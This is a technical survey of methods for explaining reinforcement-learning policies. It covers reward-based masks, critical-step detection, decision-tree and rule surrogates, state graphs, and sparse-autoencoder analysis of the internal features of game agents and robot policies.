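Training combines four aims:

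- Sufficiency: the parts together must predict the reward. The network minimises ‖Σ_i R_i(c_i, a) − r‖, where R_i is its prediction of the reward from source i.
- Sparsity: each part should make it as hard as possible to reconstruct the whole observation. In practice, the researchers penalise the sum of the mask's weights, as SSINet does.
- Orthogonality: different parts should share as little information as possible, so training minimises the mutual information between c_i and c_j.
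- Invariance: the features should stay the same when someone disturbs the irrelevant remainder.

The last aim requires knowing in advance that some feature is irrelevant. For the Atari games, Lu and colleagues chose the displayed score. They disturbed it by mixing in some of the visual statistics of screens without a score, while preserving the outlines of objects. The method can therefore learn to exclude the score, but this is easier than discovering that the score is irrelevant, because the researchers supplied that information.

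The two versions tested were R-Mask and Q-Mask. In R-Mask, the parts of the observation predict reward, but the agent still chooses its actions from the full observation. Its masks therefore show what predicts reward, but the policy may use other variables. In Q-Mask, each action-value function receives only its own part of the observation, so the masks limit what the policy can use.

The researchers measured R-Mask's faithfulness by checking how often the agent chose the same action when given only the masked parts. They also tried a "Lite" version without the sparsity and orthogonality terms.

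| Game and version | Share of the state kept | Same action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher, R-Mask | 11% | 85% |
| Gopher, R-Mask Lite | 49% | 80% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask | 44% | 66% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask Lite | 93% | 88% |

In Gopher, the full version was sparser and more faithful. In Ms. Pac-Man, its masks led to a different action about a third of the time, so they leave out a lot that the policy uses. Two of the masks also tended to look alike, probably because Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, which ties the two rewards together.

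Lu and colleagues tested Q-Mask and R-Mask on a small grid game where the correct masks are known. The agent earns 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for landing on a monster. It observes six numbers, the coordinates of the agent, the treasure and the monster. The correct mask for the treasure reward hides the monster's coordinates, and the correct mask for the monster penalty hides the treasure's. They scored the masks by their distance from these answers and treated a score below 1 as good. Q-Mask scored 0.51 and R-Mask scored 1.91.

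In the paper's example, R-Mask still predicted the rewards fairly well (2.29 for reaching the treasure and −2.19 for hitting the monster), so accurate reward predictions are not evidence that the masks are right. The game also does not test whether R-Mask can separate out variables that affect neither reward, because all six coordinates affect one or the other.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs a task with several sources of reward, and that many sources would require more computation. Restricting what the agent sees can also reduce its performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, the average return was 19.8 with Q-Mask and 27.9 with R-Mask.

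### Which moments decide the result?

Three other methods use reward to find the time steps that determine how an episode ends. They reduce the number of time steps that need explaining but not the number of observation variables.

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues collect episodes from a trained agent and fit a model to predict each episode's final reward. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, summarises the observations and actions. A statistical model then captures similarities between steps and between episodes. The last stage is a weighted sum over time steps, and each weight serves as a measure of that step's importance. In a Pong episode that the agent won, the method highlighted the steps where the agent hit the ball. In a losing episode, it highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed.

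To check the weights, the researchers made the agent act randomly during 30 steps that the method had marked as important. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 points when the best of four other methods chose the steps.

EDGE's weights are the same for every episode, although the researchers also suggest ways to adapt them. Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, calculate new weights for each episode instead:

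r = Σ_t θ(x_t) g(x_t) + b

Here x_t summarises the episode up to step t, and θ and g are neural networks. The value θ(x_t) is the importance of step t in that episode. They applied the method to driving and three computer security tasks. It helped them find two errors in the reward function of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on computer networks. Microsoft's team acknowledged both errors.

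*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) finds the important steps by using a second network to decide, at each step, whether the agent follows its policy or acts at random. This network is trained to randomise as many steps as possible while keeping the expected total reward close to the original. For example, a Pong agent can act at random while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle.

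Across ten tasks, the randomised agents' total reward differed from the original by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. When the researchers randomised the 10% of steps that the method ranked most important in Pong, the win rate fell by 85 points, compared with 63 when EDGE chose the steps. They note that the method can miss important steps whose good and bad effects cancel out.

These methods could greatly reduce the number of observations to explain. An average game in Yang and colleagues' Pong experiments lasted 1,634 steps, so looking only at the most important 10% would leave about 163 observations. But each of those still contains all its pixels. StateMask can't distinguish an agent that follows the ball from one that follows the opponent's paddle, because it changes the agent's actions rather than what it sees, and both agents would need to act correctly at much the same moments.

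The models in EDGE and AIRS also take the observations as input, so irrelevant variables could mislead them. For example, if a displayed score predicts the final result well, a step could get a high weight because it shows the score, even if nothing the agent did at that step affected the result.

Lu and colleagues suggest using a method like EDGE to find the critical steps and their own masks to find the relevant features within them. This combination would suit someone who wants to know why an agent won or lost. It could still miss a policy's response to an irrelevant variable if the response occurs only at steps where the choice of action doesn't affect the result.

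## Can a whole policy be rewritten as a tree, rules or a graph of states?

Masks explain a policy one observation at a time, whereas a surrogate is a simpler model that describes the whole policy. To build one, researchers run the policy, record each observation with the policy's action, and fit the surrogate to these examples. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, and ends each branch in a leaf that gives an action.

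At each step, CART, the standard algorithm for growing trees, picks the question that best separates the actions in the examples. A variable the policy does not use can therefore appear in the tree because it predicts the policy's actions.

### Training a tree on its own mistakes

A tree that has learned only from the policy's own games will struggle after its first error, because the error leads to situations that the policy never met. An older imitation method, DAgger, lets the tree play and asks the policy what it would have done in each situation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, build on DAgger in an algorithm called VIPER:

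1. Let the policy play several episodes. In later rounds, let the latest tree play instead.
2. Label each state in these episodes with the action the original policy would take there, and add the results to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the examples, choosing each state s with probability proportional to V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).
4. Train a new tree on this set with CART.
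5. Repeat, and keep the best tree from all the rounds.

The weight in step 3 is the difference between the policy's expected return and the return after the worst action, so it is large in states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. When an agent is balancing a pole on a cart, for example, one wrong push can drop the pole and lose all later reward. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which counting disagreements with the original policy ranks the worse of two simple policies higher. That policy disagrees in a single state and gets no reward, while the other disagrees almost everywhere and gets nearly the maximum.

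The weighting also leads to smaller trees. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger needed 3,459. VIPER's trees can still be larger than necessary for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

However, the weighting can hide a policy's response to an irrelevant variable. In cell 3 of the corridor, every action earns 10, so the weight is zero and VIPER never trains on those states. The tree therefore won't show whether the policy chooses its direction there by lamp colour. Masks that match reward have the same problem. When the original policy has no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of its action probabilities instead. The weight is then large wherever the policy strongly prefers one action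 to another, which would include cell 3.

### Choosing the variables

A tree can take raw pixels as input, but questions such as whether the red value of pixel 20,317 is above 112 would mean little to a reader. Bastani and colleagues instead gave their Pong tree the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of the agent's paddle, although the original policy, a deep Q-network, played from images.

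This list leaves out the opponent's paddle. If the network relied on that paddle, as the deep Q-network that Blüml and colleagues tested apparently did, the tree could not have shown this. A list of sensible variables keeps irrelevant ones out of the explanation even if the policy uses them.

### A perfect imitation with the wrong variable

Adding the opponent's paddle to the list creates a different risk. Suppose a Pong policy moves up if h + v is above zero and down otherwise, where h is the height of the ball relative to the agent's paddle and v is the ball's upward velocity. The policy ignores the opponent. But the game makes the opponent line up with the ball, as *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out, so suppose the opponent's relative height o equals h + v in every state the policy visits. Six of these states might be:

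| h | v | o | Policy's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Up |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | Up |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | Up |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | Down |
| −2 | 1 | −1 | Down |
| −2 | −1 | −3 | Down |

The question "is o above 0?" reproduces all six actions, while no single question about h or v reproduces more than five. CART will therefore split on o, and its tree will match the policy perfectly even though the policy does not use o. A tree without o needs two questions ("is h above 1.5?" and, if not, "is v above 1.5?"), so a preference for small trees also favours the wrong variable.

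If the opponent is fixed at o = −1 while the ball moves as before, the policy's actions stay the same, but the tree always moves down and agrees with the policy in only three of the six states. Conversely, a policy that follows the opponent could produce a tree that uses only the ball's position.

Training the tree on its own games doesn't solve this problem, because the opponent follows the ball however badly the tree plays, so their positions stay correlated. The tree's mistakes can break a correlation that comes from the agent's habits, like the one between the timer and Sonic's position, because the tree may reach the same place at a different time. Other correlations have to be tested by deliberately separating the variables and measuring the agreement again.

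Irrelevant variables can also enter a tree by chance. Suppose ten examples reach a branch, five labelled "up" and five "down". The chance that some threshold on a random variable separates them perfectly is 2/252, or about 0.8%. With 1,000 such variables, an average of about eight will separate the examples perfectly. With twenty examples, ten of each kind, the expected number falls to about 0.01. Researchers can therefore avoid most chance splits by generating more states and labelling them with the original policy.

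### Sixteen features and a few dozen examples

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, build surrogates for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner from images. An image-processing network first reduces each observation, which consists of four frames with 28,224 pixels in all, to 16 features. The method then has four steps:

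1. Compute Shapley values for the 16 features in states from 1,000 episodes.
2. Cluster the states by these values, with as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a state about equally far from both centres, and ask the policy for its action there.
4. Fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to these labelled states.

Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, while RoadRunner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. The surrogates learn from only that many examples, so some of their splits may be due to chance. An earlier version of SILVER inferred each action from the clusters without querying the policy, which is ambiguous when there are more than two actions.

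These trees are not easy to understand, even with fewer variables. One branch of the tree for a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,305, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,695. Feature 12 could respond to a ghost, the displayed score or both. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning and plan to use vision-language models to obtain more meaningful ones.

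The trees generally kept more of the return than the regressions did. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree for the PPO agent scored slightly higher than the agent, and the surrogates for the other two agents scored slightly lower. Linear regression usually did worst, perhaps because it treats the numbers that label the actions as quantities, as if action 6 were halfway between actions 5 and 7.

How often a simpler model agreed with the original agent was not a reliable guide to its return. A logistic regression chose the same action as the PPO agent 82.9% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man but scored poorly. A tree for a deep Q-network in RoadRunner agreed with the network only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly higher than it did. The tree may play well, but it explains the network poorly because it chooses a different action in almost half of the states.

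### Questions that combine variables

An ordinary tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold, so it may need many questions to approximate a rule such as h + v > 0. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use questions about weighted sums of variables. Their method is for policies with continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, and it works as follows:

1. Run the policy, cluster the states it visits, and create new states by adding random noise to the cluster centres. Ask the policy for its action in each new state.
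2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the states vary most. Within these, search for the weighted sum that best divides the states.
3. In each leaf, fit a linear formula for the action, and drop any variable that contributes almost nothing.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both, and simplify the result into rules.
5. Let the rules control the agent, add the states where they differ greatly from the policy, and train again.

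In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Two rules were enough to match the original policy's return. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's position and v its velocity.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and two rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit, on nine control tasks with up to 17 observation variables. ORCAID kept at least as much of the policy's return as the other methods on every task except a running robot, where Cubist did slightly better. That difference was not statistically significant, and Cubist's models were consistently larger. Ordinary trees and RuleFit sometimes kept less than 75% of the return. ORCAID's actions were also generally closer to the policy's, but closer agreement did not always bring a higher return, because small errors can accumulate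 over an episode.

The noise in step 1 is meant to make the rules cope better with small errors, but it should also help expose spurious variables, because it changes each continuous variable independently. In the Pong example, the noise would sometimes move the opponent's paddle without the ball, and the policy's actions would show which of the two affects them.

PCA could make irrelevant variables more of a problem because it selects the directions in which states vary most, whether or not the policy responds to them. If an observation had ten relevant variables and 1,000 independent noise variables with similar variance, the selected directions would consist mostly of noise. The nine tasks do not test this. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that larger problems may need feature selection or another way to reduce the number of variables.

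### A graph of similar states

A tree shows what the agent does in each state but not what happens next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

Their algorithm first groups the states by the policy's action. For each group c and each yes-or-no variable f, it then calculates an importance score:

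I_f(c) = (V̄₀ − V̄₁) √(p₀ p₁)

V̄₀ and p₀ are the average value and proportion of the group's states with f = 0, and V̄₁ and p₁ are the same quantities for f = 1. The algorithm splits the group on the variable whose score has the largest absolute value, and repeats this until every score is below a threshold. A node's explanation lists the variables that the algorithm split on to create that node.

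Topin and Veloso tested this on a simulated factory in which an agent makes items out of other items. With 15 items, there are 32,768 states. When the algorithm received data on 10% of the states, it classified variables as important or unimportant with more than 93% accuracy. As the factory grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of nodes in the graph increased more slowly than the number of items.

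This kind of grouping can discard irrelevant differences. If the corridor has 20 lamps that vary independently of everything else, the average value is the same whether a lamp is on or off, so the roughly one million lamp patterns for each position can collapse into one group.

But the score measures a variable's relationship to value, not its effect on the action. A bonus signal that is on half the time and adds 5 to the expected return would score 2.5 in absolute value, even if the policy ignored it. A variable with no influence on value can also get a score because it correlates with one that has influence. On a dry floor, the robot should go right from both cell 1 and cell 2, which are worth 8.1 and 9. If the lamp is always red in cell 1 and green in cell 2, lamp colour and position both score 0.45.

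The algorithm can also miss a variable that determines the action. If the policy chooses its direction in cell 3 by lamp colour, the first step puts the red and green situations in different groups because the actions differ. Within cell 3, each group contains only one lamp colour, so the algorithm doesn't split on colour or list it as important.

### Grouping states by what the policy needs

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, use learned masks to form the groups. A network assigns each state to a group, and each group has a mask g with one weight for each variable. The masked state is

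ŝ = g ⊙ s + (1 − g) ⊙ s₀

where s₀ is the state at the start of an episode. Training keeps the policy's action probabilities for ŝ close to those for s, as SSINet does for images. It also penalises large masks and encourages each state to belong clearly to one group. If the policy ignores a variable, its weight can fall to zero, and differences in that variable give the network no reason to form separate groups.

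To test the groups, Bekkemoen and Langseth replaced the policy with one fixed action per group. In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to flap through gaps between pipes, the average return was 458 with 11 groups, compared with 480 for the original policy. With groups based on the similarity of the raw states, it was 2. In a pole-balancing task, the return stayed at the full 500 with ASAP's groups but was 44 with groups based on raw similarity. Flappy Bird has 12 variables and the pole task has 4, so raw similarity can be misleading even when there are few variables.

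The masks show importance relative to the starting state, so a weight of zero does not necessarily mean that the policy ignores a variable. In one Mountain Car group, the weights for position and velocity were both zero because the policy acted there as it did at the start. In one Flappy Bird group, the bird was flapping towards the second gap, but the mask highlighted the first pipe. Bekkemoen and Langseth suggest that the agent used the first pipe to judge its height relative to the second, but they did not test this by moving the pipe. The penalty on large masks may instead have selected one of several redundant variables.

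### Which explanation helps people predict an agent?

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) compared four ways of presenting the same policy, a decision tree three questions deep that drove a simulated car on a motorway. Each of the 231 participants saw it as a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program. They watched four clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without the explanation and then with it.

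After adjusting for earlier performance, people who saw the tree diagram answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than those who read the paragraph, and about 1.3 more than those who read the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Among people with more computer science experience, text did worse relative to trees and programs, both in prediction accuracy and in some ratings.

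The experiment measures how readable explanations are when they match the policy exactly, as all four did. Tambwekar and Gombolay warn that a tree fitted to a neural network may only approximate it. A reader who follows such a tree correctly will still mispredict the network's actions wherever the two differ. Qian and Zhao also tested their Ms. Pac-Man tree on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, but scored the answers against the tree's actions rather than the original agent's.

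### Small trees and faithful trees

VIPER's Pong tree has 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves, whereas a tree with three levels of questions has at most 8 leaves. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a running robot kept 96% of the network's return but needed 9,757 nodes. They wanted trees that a computer could verify, and size matters less for that purpose. A person would need a much smaller tree, but *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree will perform badly if it cannot approximate the original policy well.

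Researchers often measure readability without people. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts leaves, and *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures how much time and memory a policy needs to choose an action. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count parameters and also have language models rate the explanations. Measures of size would favour the one-question Pong tree even though it uses the wrong variable.

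One way to avoid the conflict is to discard the network and put the tree in control. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated the principle on a simplified version of Pong, where a 31-node tree earned a perfect score in ordinary play. Using a verification program, they found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, an error the original network did not make. They added a question at the top of the tree and proved that the corrected tree never loses. The proof does not apply to the network, but this doesn't matter if the tree is playing.

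Another option is to train the tree by reinforcement learning from the start, as SYMPOL does in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). The researchers found that trees fitted to finished neural networks often lost a lot of information. They also trained an agent on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. They could see from the finished tree that the agent relied on these fixed positions, and they expected it to get stuck if the layout changed. It did get stuck when they moved the goal or the lava, and they then retrained it with varied layouts.

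## What do a policy's internal features reveal?

A surrogate tree describes which actions a network takes, but not how it computes them. Between the observation and the action, the network produces several layers of intermediate numbers, called hidden activations. Researchers search these activations for features, which here means patterns that correspond to something a person can name, such as a coin or a closing gripper.

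This approach could help with irrelevant variables because a network may discard some of them on the way to its output. If the background leaves no trace in a layer that all the information passes through, it can't affect the action, but later layers may still ignore any trace that remains.

### Object detectors in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers studied an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. They trained the agent with PPO for about two billion time steps, using a single network for the policy and the value estimate. The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, so the value estimate is in effect the discounted probability of completing the level.

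They explained this estimate through the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the whole image. If A(x) stands for this layer's activations and F computes the value from them, the attributions are

∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα ⊙ A(x)

This method applies integrated gradients to hidden activations instead of pixels, with all activations at zero as the baseline. The attributions add up to F(A(x)) − F(0).

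The layer has 32 channels, one per filter, at many positions in the image, which is too much to read. The researchers reduced it as follows:

1. Calculate the attributions for a few thousand observations.
2. Arrange them in a table with a row for each position in each observation and a column for each channel. Put positive and negative attributions in separate rows, so that no entry is negative.
3. Approximate the table as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation, and it yields a few weighted combinations of channels.
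4. Name each combination by looking at the image patches where it is most active.

The combinations detected coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and other objects. They also helped explain errors. In one frame, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. The error lasted one step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

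Correlated objects make these attributions ambiguous. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. A negative attribution for the wall would therefore not mean that walls make failure more likely.

### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

Attributions to the value estimate don't show that the policy uses the same features, so the researchers edited the network. If v is the direction of a feature among the channels, the matrix

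P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever part of the activations lies along v. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that later layers no longer received the feature. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage it failed, by cause:

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to enemies moving left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
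| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly affected the intended object, which is good evidence that the policy used these features. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the increase for those moving right.)

But the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. With buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit produced about 39% of the resulting increase in failures, and further edits could not get much beyond 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network therefore had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which an explanation based on this one feature would leave out.

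### Clearer features with more levels

When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, the features were much harder to interpret and often focused on irrelevant background objects. The value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. To measure the effect, they trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of the features made sense. The averages were:

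| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | New levels completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so success in training gave no sign of the difference.

The researchers proposed a diversity hypothesis, which says that features at a given level of abstraction usually become interpretable if training is varied enough at that level, and usually do not otherwise. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the interpretable features were object detectors. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the features in earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colours. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. The interpretability ratings were subjective,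 the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

If the hypothesis is right, the effect of irrelevant detail depends on how much it varies in training. When there are few levels, a policy can identify the level from its background and so predict what comes next. The background becomes less useful as the number of levels grows, and in Song and colleagues' calculation, irrelevant features then contribute a smaller share of the action.

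But adding irrelevant variation does not always help. The CoinRun researchers also trained agents with randomly generated artwork and with noise added to the images. They hoped these changes would improve a technique that generates images to strongly activate a chosen neuron, but they saw no noticeable difference. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows that training on diverse layouts can still leave an important correlation intact. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level. An agent trained on these levels usually ignored a coin placed in the middle and ran to the end. Training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent collect them wherever they appeared. These experiments tested behaviour, not how clear the agent's features were, but they illustrate why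 finding a coin detector doesn't show that an agent is pursuing coins.

### Separating mixed activations

In many networks, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more quantities than it has neurons, so each neuron carries parts of several. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network, trained on the policy's recorded activations h, that converts them into a longer list of numbers z and back again:

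z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec, which has length 1, is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second favours explanations with few active features.

In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons but represents three things. The ball has direction (1, 0), the lamp (0, 1) and the score (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) could mean a ball of strength 3 and a lamp of strength 4, or a score of strength 5. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is 7λ for the ball and lamp and 5λ for the score, so training the autoencoder favors the score. That interpretation is usually right if few things are present at once.

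The same preference can merge things that always occur together into one feature. If the ball and the opponent's paddle always had strengths in the ratio 3 to 4, the preference would favor one combined feature over two separate ones. That feature would not show which of them the policy follows.

The autoencoder's objective also doesn't take the policy's actions into account. If the background causes large changes in the activations, the autoencoder has to represent it to keep the reconstruction error low, whether or not later layers use it.

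### Reproducing the policy's outputs too

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the policy's outputs. Its agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which it places nine objects into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. One of two hidden rules determines the right bucket for each shape, and no shape has the same right bucket under both rules. Colour is irrelevant, and the agent needs position only to select an object. The researchers trained the agent on scripted examples and then by reinforcement learning with A2C.

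Their autoencoder minimises

‖D(z) − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

where D reconstructs the activations, ℓ is the policy's list of logits, and G is a linear function that predicts these logits from z. The weight α is 0.1.

Suppose that leaving out an object's colour would add 2 to the reconstruction error and nothing to the logit error, while leaving out its shape would add 1 to the reconstruction error and 30 to the logit error. If the autoencoder had room for only one feature and were trained on reconstruction alone, it would keep colour. With the last term, which weights the logit error by 0.1, leaving out shape would add 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4 to the loss and leaving out colour would still add 2, so the autoencoder would keep shape. With more room, it may keep both. The term also favours any feature that predicts the action, including one that is merely correlated with it.

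For each shape and bucket, Tan and colleagues selected the features that, when active, coincided with the agent choosing that shape or bucket at least 80% of the time. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in all of those involving a given bucket. The features were less precise as groups because their errors accumulated. When any feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time. Some individual features matched recognisable strategies, such as trying a circle in bucket 1 at the start of a game to find out which rule applied.

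The researchers scored only shapes and buckets, so the results don't show how much the autoencoder represented colour. They also applied the autoencoder only to saved activations and didn't change any features while the agent played.

### Robots trained by imitation

Much of the 2026 work on sparse autoencoders in policies concerns vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The models discussed here learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward. They can pick up any cue that predicts the demonstrator's movements, and their features may differ from those of an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

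In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) provide the closest later test of the diversity hypothesis. They trained autoencoders on two VLA models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, and classified features as general or memorised. A general feature might respond to grasping in many scenes, while a memorised one responds to a particular training episode. Most features were memorised, and fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation. Training on DROID, a larger and more varied dataset, led to more general features. This supports part of the hypothesis, but the study measured how widely features apply, not how understandable they are.

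Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that the large share of memorised features comes partly from the method used to find them. By their account, Swann and colleagues averaged the activations from all parts of a frame before training the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues instead processed each part separately and kept a feature's name only if the name was at least 90% precise on new episodes. They found many general features in the trained policy and none in an untrained copy of OpenVLA. The number of general features found may therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as the policy.

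### Present but unused

A network can represent a feature that doesn't affect what the policy does. Suppose one hidden neuron represents the ball, another represents the lamp, and the logit for moving up is 2 × ball + 0 × lamp. An autoencoder or a linear probe (a simple model trained to read information from activations) would find the lamp, but changing the lamp's neuron would never change the action.

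*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied six robot policies over more than 420,000 runs. In every model that takes instructions, a probe could identify the type of instruction the model had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet on tasks where the scene made the goal clear, one of these models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 100% of the time with the correct instruction and 96% of the time with none. On tasks where the scene left the goal ambiguous, removing the instruction reduced its success rate from 98% to 12%. How much a policy relies on information it encodes can therefore depend on the task.

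Even if a feature predicts success or failure, the policy may not use it. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 runs of OpenVLA. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was most active, 29 failed. The feature was active while the robot stayed almost still near an object, so it may have reflected the failure without causing it.

An accurate reconstruction can also leave out what the policy needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced OpenVLA's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. At layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and such errors build up over a run. The π0.5 model's success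 rate stayed above 95% in the same test.

### Changing a feature while the policy runs

To test whether a policy uses its lamp feature, a researcher can change that feature's activation, leave the others alone, and see whether the action probabilities change. A change of the same size in a random direction is a control, because any large disturbance might alter the action. Measuring action probabilities matters because the critic may use features that the actor ignores.

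Replacing the activations with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the autoencoder's errors. Jin and colleagues avoid this by adding only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

where z′ is the edited list of features. In OpenVLA, they selected five features whose activity changed at key moments, such as grasping. Setting one of these to zero reduced the success rate by 19.2 points on average, while doing the same to random features changed it by 0.7 points. A drop in success shows that the policy depends on a feature, but not what the feature represents. More specific evidence came from π0.5, where making one feature 1.5 times as strong caused the robot to lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher and still complete the task in all 20 trials.

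A feature's effect can even be the opposite of what its name suggests. When Ahmed and colleagues fixed named features at high values in OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 directions. In π0.5, however, forcing up a feature that was normally active before movement in the +x direction reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were used. The policy evidently used the feature, but the feature's usual activity did not reliably predict its effect.

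Larger edits can be harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues recorded activations while π0.5 did one task and inserted them during another. The robot followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. In tests on a physical arm, they moved the target object by 10–15 cm, and with the activations inserted, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the activations store a movement tied to fixed coordinates. But they overwrote the last two layers of the part that generates movements, so the current scene could have little influence on the result. Without the insertion, the arm reached for the moved object, so the normal policy was using the object's position.

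If removing a feature has no effect, the policy may still use the same information through another feature. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the concept and task combinations they tested, depending on the model. They attribute this to redundancy, which also limited the CoinRun edit. To show that a policy ignores the lamp, researchers would have to change the lamp itself in many situations and find that the action probabilities never change.

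### Removing neurons from reward-trained policies

Researchers have also removed neurons from policies trained on reward. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports Pong agents in which only a few neurons in one hidden layer were active, in some cases just one. Removing the active neurons always reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible. The inactive neurons contributed nothing, so far fewer neurons need explaining, but a single neuron could still combine the ball, the opponent's paddle and something irrelevant.

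Another way to choose what to remove is to use a co-activation graph, in which each node is a neuron and each link shows how strongly two neurons' activations are correlated. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) built such graphs for a deep Q-network in a taxi game. They used PageRank to rank neurons, including those that receive the observation variables. PageRank gives a high score to nodes strongly linked to other high-scoring nodes.

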